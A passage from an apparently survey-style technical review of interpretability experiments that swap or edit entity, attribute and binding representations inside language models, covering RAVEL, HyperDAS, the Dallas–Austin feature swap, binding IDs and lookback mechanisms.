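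Newer designs have not changed RAVEL results much. In June, *C2R* (2026) reported that a new training method left the RAVEL score about level with the standard version. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reported a RAVEL score of 0.717 for one of its autoencoders, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an Iso score of 0.736. Both papers used RAVEL as one of several checks, and neither had isolating facts about entities as its main aim.

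### Which attributes come apart

Huang and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, a city's language could be separated from its continent but not from its country, and that latitude and longitude were also hard to separate. They learned a subspace for one attribute and counted how often swapping it also changed each of the others. With DAS, for example, swapping the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because many time zone names include the continent, as in "Asia/Tokyo". MDAS removed most of these side effects, but language and country remained linked, as did latitude and longitude.

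Such a link can be hard to see in the Iso score, which averages over all the other attributes. A city has five others, so if every successful change of country also changed the language, Iso would fall by at most 20 points. MDAS changed the country in 65.6% of cases, so the drop would be about 13 points. Its Iso score of 82.7 for country is therefore possible even if the language changes almost every time the country does.

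Country and language might be linked because they share directions in the entity's state. Alternatively, the state might hold them separately, and later layers might compute the language from the country. Christ and colleagues found that linear maps for different country-related facts are interchangeable, which gives some support to shared directions. Either way, a swap at the entity's token would change both answers.

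It is more puzzling that latitude and longitude are hard to separate. Huang and colleagues chose them because they are only weakly correlated in the world, though both have numbers as answers, so correlated facts in the training data can't easily explain the difficulty. The model may encode them in a common format, or the search may have had too little information about them to use. At layer 7, a linear classifier identified only 18% of latitudes and 13% of longitudes for unseen cities.

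A low Iso score also doesn't always mean an edit failed. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, and its residents would probably speak Japanese. RAVEL counts these consequences as side effects because it measures whether the model's representations are separable. Someone trying to change a belief would want at least the continent to change with the country. Ripple-effect tests, which researchers use on weight edits, count such changes as successes. An edit with a perfect RAVEL score for country would leave the model answering that Paris is in Japan and in Europe, which is hard to call a coherent belief.

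### Entangled in the model or missed by the search

Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the model itself entangles them. But all five methods edit one token in one layer and assume that the attribute occupies a set of linear directions or coordinates. If the model spreads information about a city's language over several tokens, all five could fail in the same way.

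Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, tested a more flexible search on Llama 3 8B. They trained a second network that receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's hidden states for both prompts. For each pair of prompts, it selects which tokens to edit and which 128 directions to exchange. With one network for each entity type, the average score was 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. The best results again came from around layer 15.

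For cities, both parts of the score improved:

| Method | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric version | 76.9 | 90.9 |

MDAS must therefore have missed some of the separation available in the same model. Weaker edits alone could have raised Iso, but they would not also have raised Cause.

The extra flexibility also makes the results harder to interpret. The second network could have learned to make the swap only when the receiver's prompt was about the target attribute. It would then have scored high on Cause and Iso even if the model stored every attribute in the same directions. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the relevant part of the prompt from the network. They acknowledge a broader risk that a powerful search will put new information into the model. Changing a learned subspace of any kind can sometimes produce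 an effect that seems to have been found in the model.

The standard version can read an attribute from one place and write it to another. For three-token city names, it usually took information from the last token of the donor's name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the receiver's. If a model keeps an attribute in a particular place, reading and writing should both work there. The symmetric version is a useful check because it encourages this by treating the donor and receiver alike. It did slightly better on cities overall, but on verbs Cause fell from 93.0 to 42.3 and Iso from 98.9 to 82.9. The case for separable attributes is therefore much stronger for cities than for verbs.

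HyperDAS's results leave it unclear whether the difficult pairs can be separated. The directions it found for latitude and longitude were very similar, which fits the earlier finding that the two are entangled. Its city scores are averages over all six attributes, so they don't show how well it separated country from language.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained MDAS on Llama 3.1 8B and found that its language subspace gave the expected result in only 14.3% of held-out swaps. To find out where it worked, they linked two cities whenever swaps in both directions had the expected effect, which was true of only about 10% of pairs. The linked cities formed tight groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking places. About 98% of swaps within these groups succeeded, while swaps between languages mostly failed.

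Success within these groups is weak evidence that an edit works, because an edit that changes nothing would also pass. If the donor and receiver are both English-speaking cities, the expected answer is "English" before and after the swap. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the language only by discarding most of the information about it. The subspace separated a few large groups but did not represent language in general.

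The original results for Llama 2 7B show the same weakness. On unseen wordings, MDAS had an Iso score of 90.3 for language but changed the language only 20% of the time. Even the score of 70 that Mueller and colleagues report could reflect a modest effect, since an Iso score of 90 and a Cause score of 50 average to 70.

Evidence from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 suggests that a city's continent is largely separable from its other attributes. Much of the apparent isolation of language comes from swaps that fail to change the language. The gains from HyperDAS suggest that better searches could separate attributes further, but a convincing language swap would have to change one city's language from French to Japanese, and another's from Japanese to Portuguese, while leaving each city in its own country.

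## Swapping an intermediate entity during reasoning: Texas and California

The RAVEL questions are about an entity named in the prompt, but other questions depend on an entity the model has to infer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first infer that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. If it does, replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to Sacramento, even though the prompt still says Dallas.

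*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The experiment tests whether the model uses a swapped entity in a further step of reasoning, a form of generalization that RAVEL does not cover.

### Features and the steps between them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead. These differ somewhat from the sparse autoencoder features tested on RAVEL. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state, whereas the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers:

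a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·h(ℓ))  and  ŷ(ℓ) = sum of W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k) over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read the hidden state h(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each active feature adds its own vector to the estimated MLP output in its layer and in later layers, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate for layer ℓ. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

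Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives examples from the same question about Dallas. One feature responds to Texas and its cities and counties, another to "capital" in the financial sense, and a third to names of states, making the word "governor" more likely to follow. Features therefore don't correspond neatly to steps of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, by the role they seemed to play. Their Texas group includes several features, one of which responds to texts about law and government in Texas.

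They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, while the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups make "Austin" more likely, partly by activating features that specifically promote that word. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku apparently uses both two-step reasoning and an association between the two cities.

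### Putting California in place of Texas

The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing the real model:

1. Run "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and identify the features that represent California.
2. Run the same prompt with "Dallas" and set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activation.
3. Activate the California features at +2 times their strength.
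4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

This is an additive edit. In simplified form, and assuming that the strength in step 3 is relative to the Oakland prompt, it adds

Δ = −3·Σ aᵢ·dᵢ + 2·Σ a′ⱼ·d′ⱼ

The first sum covers the Texas features, with activations aᵢ and vectors dᵢ, and the second covers the California features. The factor is −3 because the edit changes the Texas activations from their normal value to −2 times that value. A factor of −1 would have been enough to remove Texas. The edit pushes the hidden state well beyond that, to negative activations that the transcoder could never produce because its features are always positive or zero.

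Without an edit, Haiku gave Austin a probability of 98%. The researchers also tried four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| City in the donor prompt | Features inserted | Strength | New top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | +2 | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | +2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8 | Victoria, 92% |
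| Shanghai | China | +8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople, 93% |

The three places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into a computation already set up for a state.

California is the best-known example but probably the least informative of the five. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features without inserting others, Haiku's main answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Sacramento seems to be one of the model's default answers when it has to name a state capital without having identified the state. A default answer doesn't explain Atlanta or Constantinople, so those results are better evidence that the inserted features determined the output.

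The inserted features might also have promoted "Atlanta" directly, without the model looking up a capital. The suppression tests are evidence against this, at least for Texas. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged but greatly weakened the features that promote "Austin". An active representation of Texas was therefore not enough to produce the usual answer. Inserting the Georgia features into a question about governors would be a more direct test.

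### The belief about Dallas

A model that believed Dallas was in California would also answer "Sacramento", but it would give other unusual answers too. It might put Dallas in the Pacific time zone, leave it out of a list of Texan cities, and perhaps conclude that nearby Fort Worth was in California. The swap gives no reason to expect these other answers, because it overwrites only the result of the step from Dallas to Texas. It leaves the link between them in the model's weights unchanged, so without the edit the model still places Dallas in Texas.

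Haiku's answer of "Beijing" after the China swap is hard to interpret as a belief that Dallas is a Chinese city. More plausibly, the later layers name the capital of whichever place the edit supplies. Like Wang and Xu's subject swaps, the edit changes which entity the model is answering about in a single run. Here, though, the model had inferred the original entity itself, and the replacement fed into a second step. Tests of weight edits check whether the model makes the same kind of inference after a lasting change to the fact itself.

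### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes that show a mechanism exists but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small part of what the model does. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any edits, which makes it less likely that they fitted the groups to the results.

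The transcoder is also only an approximation. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with their largest transcoder and got the same next word as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they note that this doesn't guarantee that the two models reach the answer in the same way. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one token to another.

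### Swaps among fifty states

Five swaps in one prompt are too few to establish a success rate. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) tested swaps between every ordered pair of the 50 US states in Gemma 2 2B, an open model, using a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

Grouping features by hand for 50 graphs would take a long time, so the researchers automated it. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and fixed rules classify each feature by the words on which it peaks. For example, the rules labelled one feature as promoting the word "capital" because it peaked on various small words just before "capital" across the probes, although it had looked as though it responded to the word "is".

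In one swap, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, which is in Indiana. When they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital, the answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul". They ran similar swaps on three other kinds of two-step question. As a control, they edited the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

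| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The 72.8% is the share of pairs for which at least one of Birardi and Paulo's attempts worked. They searched for a strength that worked and could edit the features for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination of the three, so the figure does not measure the success of replacing the state alone. Some of the successful edits amplified features for the new capital itself, as in the Minnesota example. This is closer to inserting the answer than to changing a step on the way to it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues inserted only the features for the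 new place.

The test for success was also lenient, since the model's continuation only had to contain the first token of the new capital's name. But some failures may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Edits rarely worked when the new state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, and Gemma often failed to name those states' capitals even without an edit.

The comparison with random features is still convincing, because the strength of the random edits was chosen by a similar search. Editing the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of their labels, also did poorly, at 4.2% for the states. Producing the new answer matters more than suppressing the old one, because in three of the four kinds of question, random edits suppressed the original answer more than the labelled edits did but rarely produced the intended replacement.

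The automatic groups did about as well as human-labelled ones. For swaps that changed another state to Texas, the researchers compared their automatic group of Texas features with one that people had labelled. The automatic group produced "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and the human-labelled group did so for 38.

Finding the intermediate step may not require a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method identified 257 influential neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. The Texas group contained only two neurons, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states.

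Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron from the group that promotes capitals on 50 questions of this kind. By changing its activation, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently produced the result of the first step, and it output that result when the second step failed. These experiments support the two-step account, but they only suppressed or strengthened neurons that were already active, so they don't show that one state can replace another.

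### Moving the intermediate entity to an earlier layer

A model can know both facts needed to answer a two-step question and still fail to combine them. Two teams had already tried to correct such errors in 2024 by moving representations of intermediate entities.

In their Patchscopes experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took Vicuna 13B's hidden state for the description of the company and placed it where the model would process the company in the second question, about its chief executive. On a small set of questions, accuracy rose from about 20% to 50%. The researchers had chosen questions whose two steps the model could answer separately, so the patch didn't need to supply a new fact.

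In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for such failures. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They found that models typically identify the first person in early layers and recall the second in later ones. A model processes each token through its layers only once, so if the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second.

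They tested this with back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run on the same prompt. The model can then process "John Lennon" again with the layers it had already passed. At least one such patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than to the success rate of a usable method, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each question and counted the question as repaired if any combination worked. Some of those repairs may also have been luck. The result still suggests that the depth of an edit matters for reasoning as well as for simple recall. An edit that introduces California in a late layer might change the answer to "Which state is Dallas in?" but leave too few layers for the model to find Sacramento.

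### Known and unknown names

All these swaps use entities that the model knows something about. Whether the model knows an entity might also be a property that researchers can change. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that represent this property, and repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out everything in between. For each sparse autoencoder feature at the last token of the name, they calculated

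separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find a general feature, they looked at its lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. One responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Its counterpart responds to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

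Adding the "unknown" feature's vector to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it would otherwise have answered with invented facts. The same vector made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" vector reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Effects in the two larger models were similar but weaker. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these were strong interventions.

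To find out how the features work, Ferrando and colleagues patched hidden states from prompts about known names into prompts about unknown ones. The results showed information moving along the familiar route from the name's last token to the final token. Two attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" vector reduced this attention even for a known name, and adding the "known" vector increased it.

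Familiarity with a name is therefore partly separable from knowledge of facts about it. A name can gain the "known" signal without gaining any true attributes, and the model then invents some. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in Haiku where this seems to happen without an edit. The model recognized a researcher's name, wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of their papers, and made one up.

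The separation is less clear in the other direction. The "unknown" vector probably doesn't erase a player's birthplace or team, since it makes the heads attend less to the name that holds them. Reading those facts from the name's state after the edit would test this directly. But the edit would score badly on isolation by RAVEL's standard, because it replaces answers about the player's other attributes with refusals. "Known" behaves more like a control on whether the model reads a player's attributes than like another attribute. If so, inserting a fact into the state of an unfamiliar name may not be enough to make the model use it.

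## Facts stated in the prompt: swapping states and bindings

A prompt can also supply facts that were not in a model's training data, such as which of two waiters poured the coffee. The entity and the attribute both appear in the text, so each has its own tokens and hidden states. An experimenter can change one without changing the other, which is much harder when the model must retrieve the attribute from the entity's name alone. The model must also represent which attribute belongs to which entity. Researchers call this binding, and they can edit it too.

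### Emptying a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early swap of this kind in BART and T5. These older models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the continuation. The encoder reads in both directions, so its state for an early word can reflect a later sentence.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text lists what every beaker holds at the start, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix, and the model has to write the next instruction. For the swap, they used two texts with the same starting list, the first ending with an instruction to empty beaker 1 and the second with an instruction to empty beaker 2. They replaced the encoder's states for the opening description of beaker 2 in the first text with the matching states from the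 second.

The words of that description are identical in both texts, so the states can differ only because of the later instruction. If the states encode the beaker's current contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty, which is true in neither text. A continuation passed if it did not involve draining, pouring or mixing either beaker.

| Encoding given to the decoder | BART: fits both beakers being empty | T5: fits both beakers being empty |
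|---|---|---|
| Text that empties beaker 1 | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Text that empties beaker 2 | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| First text, with beaker 2 from the second | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The test is lenient because any instruction about the other beakers passes, which explains why the unedited texts already scored 16–38%. But the edit raised the score substantially, and it only slightly reduced the share of continuations consistent with beaker 1 being empty, from 93–96% to about 87%.

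The swap exchanged everything in the description of beaker 2, so it replaced the whole state of that one entity only. Beaker 2 started with the same contents in both texts, so the experiment could not show whether a model represents a liquid's colour separately from its amount.

### Binding identifiers

When a text mentions two people and two countries, the model needs some way to match them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it attaches matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the tokens that belong together. In their main example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Each state is then a sum of two vectors:

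state at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b_E(0)  and  state at "France" = f(France) + b_A(0)

state at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b_E(1)  and  state at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b_A(1)

Here f represents the person or country and b represents the tag, with one version for entities (E) and another for attributes (A). To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

A tag never occurs by itself, but averaging can isolate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so they roughly cancelled out and left

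Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding Δ to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" swaps the two countries' tags. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the text has not changed. Swapping the people's tags should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the original answers. The results below are for LLaMA 30B, averaged over many pairs of people and countries.

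| Tags exchanged | Tags of Alice, France / Bob, Thailand | Predicted cities for Alice / Bob | Original answer kept, first / second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 / 1, 1 | Paris / Bangkok | 99% / 100% |
| Countries | 0, 1 / 1, 0 | Bangkok / Paris | 0% / 3% |
| People | 1, 0 / 0, 1 | Bangkok / Paris | 0% / 1% |
| Both | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | Paris / Bangkok | 97% / 99% |

A score near zero is stronger evidence than a fall to 50% would be. With two possible cities, a model with damaged states would be right about half the time, but this one almost always favoured the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. However, the scores correct for the model's preference for some answers, such as those that come later in the text, so its uncorrected answers may have switched less consistently.

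The text never mentions Paris or Bangkok, so after the swap the model still has to retrieve the capital of Thailand, and it evidently can. The edit therefore changes which country the model assigns to Alice without disturbing its stored facts about Thailand.

The change also affects further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA 65B was also told that the person living in Paris likes tan and which colours people in other cities like, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model gave the original answer 73–79% of the time without an edit, 24–28% when one pair of tags was swapped, and 71–77% when both were. Since the original answer returned after the second swap, it is unlikely that the edits had merely damaged the states.

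Tags estimated from other kinds of text also work for people and countries, though less accurately. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by replacing the tags in prompts about three people. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about people and fruit and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% by chance. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

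Models don't always use these tags, however. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the text to classify. The researchers took the states at the end of each option in a prompt with the letters swapped and copied them into this one. This almost completely switched the model's answers, even though the copied tokens were the same words in the same order and would have had the same tags. The state at "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

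A single tag per pair is also too simple when a text gives several facts about each entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, a 2026 study, describes a plane divided into cells, one for each combination of entity and relation. The researchers gradually moved the state of an attribute such as "Berlin" across this plane, and the model's predicted answer changed at the boundaries between cells. So a model can encode both the entity and the relation that an attribute belongs to.

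### Looking up the answer

Tags explain how a model could match Bob with Thailand, but not how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

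This process is called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. Here, that information is an ordering ID, which records whether a character, object or drink came first or second. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

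The model needs two lookbacks to answer. It first uses the ordering IDs of Carla and her container to find that she has the second drink, then uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers patched the final token of the prompt in Llama-3-70B. In the donor story, Carla came first and the drinks were different, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The patch had different effects at different depths:

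- After layer 56, the answer became "tea", because the patch copied an answer that the donor run had already retrieved.
- At layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the receiver's story.

After the patch, the model answers "beer", which is not the answer to either prompt. The question is about Carla in both prompts, so transferring it would have left the answer as "coffee". The middle layers must therefore hold something like "the first drink".

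A second experiment changed the binding while keeping each drink in place. The donor prompt had the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the states at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's states for the same words. Only the order information differed, yet at layers 33 to 38 the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

Prakash and colleagues also asked the model what one character believed about the other's container. The expected answer was "unknown" unless the story said that the first character could see the second. Patching in the states of a sentence that said so changed "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only up to about layer 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, both sets of tokens had to be patched together. This is expected of a lookback, because changing only the address or only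 the pointer leaves them mismatched.

The beliefs in these experiments belong to fictional characters, whereas this reference is mainly about the operational beliefs of a model. When neither character can see the other, the task requires little more than remembering who filled what. The researchers tested simple stories about which the models already answered questions correctly, and found supporting results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

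### Longer lists

With only two or three pairs, "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that order is often not enough. They designed prompts in which three possible mechanisms would give different answers. In a short example, the two lists are:

| Position | Receiver's list | Donor's list |
|---|---|---|
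| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question in the receiver prompt is what Tim loves, and the question in the donor prompt is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the final token's state just before the model retrieved its answer. If the patched state specifies the second position, the answer should be "jam". If it specifies the name Ann (a lexical mechanism), the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the receiver's list. If it points directly to the word "pie" (a reflexive mechanism), the answer should be "pie".

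"Pie" is also the donor's answer, so this test alone cannot distinguish a pointer from a copied answer. Unlike a copied answer, a pointer works only if the receiver's text contains the word. The researchers' further tests supported the pointer explanation. A pointer is useful because information in the model flows only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose state includes the drink.

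In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of a 20-item list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more important. Many of the middle answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from nearby positions, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly there. The researchers found this mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a formula combining all three reached 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

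The near-perfect swaps for two people therefore probably overstate how well exchanging a tag would work for the tenth person in a list of 20. Editing the position would leave the name and the direct pointer in place, and these could still lead the model to the old answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) treats order and name as separate signals in the part of attention that matches tokens with each other, which suggests that an edit could target each one separately.

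Feng and Steinhardt also changed the apparent positions of the tokens for two people after the model had processed them, and its answers hardly changed. This result may be consistent with the positional mechanism, because a tag can record the order in which the model read each pair without depending on the tokens' current positions. Changing those positions afterwards would then leave the tags unchanged.

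### Available information that goes unused

So far, each token has held information about one entity, but Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that a token can also hold information about the previous entity. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained a classifier to read each character's trait from the hidden states. The classifier was nearly always right at the character's own tokens and still did well at the next character's tokens. The model represented the current and previous characters along largely unrelated directions, which the researchers call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

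They then tested whether the model used both slots. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they patched either Alice's tokens or Bob's with states from a list in which Alice had a different trait:

| Question | Patch at Alice's tokens | Patch at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Changes the answer | No effect |

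A classifier can read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, but the model does not use that copy to report the trait. Editing that copy would therefore leave these answers unchanged.

The copy has other uses. For the question "Who came after Alice?", the researchers used a donor in which two characters had exchanged places. Patching the tokens of the characters after them made the model more likely to give the donor's answer. The copy also helped the model detect conflicts between neighbours. When Bogdan and Lindsey used an additive edit at Bob's trait to make the previous character seem to have the opposite trait, the model became more likely to report a conflict. Whether an edit works can therefore depend on the question as well as the token and layer.

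They also wrote sentences meant to make a model store two bindings at one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about who did what. Larger open models also made frequent errors, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts. The newer models may store both bindings at one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens, but the experiment does not show which.

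### Exchanging one term in a sum

Storing several bindings in one state needs more than adding up tags. Suppose a model represented "the linguist will see the student" at the full stop by adding vectors for "linguist", "student", "subject" and "object". The sum would be the same if the student saw the linguist. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* explores an older solution, which multiplies each word, or filler, by its role before adding the results:

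h = W·vec(f_linguist ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_student ⊗ r_object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table of products. The vec operation turns the table into a single list, and W and b convert that list into a hidden state. Each product depends on both the word and its role, so swapping the linguist and the student changes the total.

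If this description is accurate, replacing the linguist with an actor should change only one term:

h_actor = h_linguist + W·vec((f_actor − f_linguist) ⊗ r_subject)

An experimenter could then construct the state for a patch without running the model on a second sentence. The paper tests this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject, and measures how far each patch moves the model toward the other sentence's answer. Across layers and tokens, the effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

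The striking agreement is better evidence that the change is additive than that the model multiplies words by roles. A list with a separate vector for each combination, such as "linguist as subject" or "actor as subject", would predict the same constructed patch. The filler-role account is a stronger claim because it uses the same vector for "linguist" in every role. The paper supports this stronger claim with an exploratory test in which the formula also worked for some combinations of words and roles missing from its training data. All the sentences had the same simple structure, and the researchers chose the roles in advance.

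### When the stated facts change

A text can also revise its own facts, as the beaker instructions did. In BART and T5, the representation of a beaker's opening description could reflect a later instruction to drain it. A left-to-right model cannot update earlier states this way, so it has to combine the original fact and the change at a later point in the text.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on texts that place objects in seven boxes and then add, remove or move some of them. At the end of the prompt, classifiers predicted whether an object was in the box the question was about with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Accuracy was below 30% for the locations of objects across all the boxes, where chance was about 12%. The models seem to collect the relevant facts when the question arrives instead of maintaining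 an up-to-date record of every box. So there may be no single state representing "box 2 is now empty" that a researcher could move.

The model's method for removal is particularly crude. An instruction to remove a hat from a box puts a tag on "hat" that makes the model less likely to name the hat in any box. This rarely causes errors if there is only one hat and it was in that box, so Tang and colleagues designed cases where it should, and tried to repair them by erasing the tag from the object's state.

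| Case | Object wrongly missing: CodeLlama 13B, Llama 3.1 70B | Errors repaired by erasing the tag: CodeLlama 13B, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84%, 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one loses it | 56%, 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62%, 1% | 24%, 50% |

The predicted errors and partial repairs are good evidence that the tag affects the answers, especially in the smaller model. The larger model almost never made the third error, so it must have some way to account for a later instruction. In CodeLlama, classifiers could also find removal information at the box number, but erasing it there did not restore the object to the model's answers. As in the lists of characters, the model did not seem to use all the information that a classifier could read.

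A prompt can replace an order that the model learned in training. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days of the week now followed a different order, and asked which day came after a given one. They then replaced the state at that day's name with the state for another day, the donor, from the same prompt. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the answer was always the day after the donor in the prompt's order, whether new or normal. The answers matched the other order only at the chance rate of about 14%.

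The effect was clear only in the larger models. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the patch worked only in early layers or mainly under one of the two orders. David and Fomin conclude that the larger models compute the answer by applying the order in the prompt to the identity of the day. But each donor state came from a prompt with the same order as the receiver, so it may already have contained information about the next day. Patching a donor state from a prompt with the normal order into one with the new order would distinguish these possibilities.

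### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

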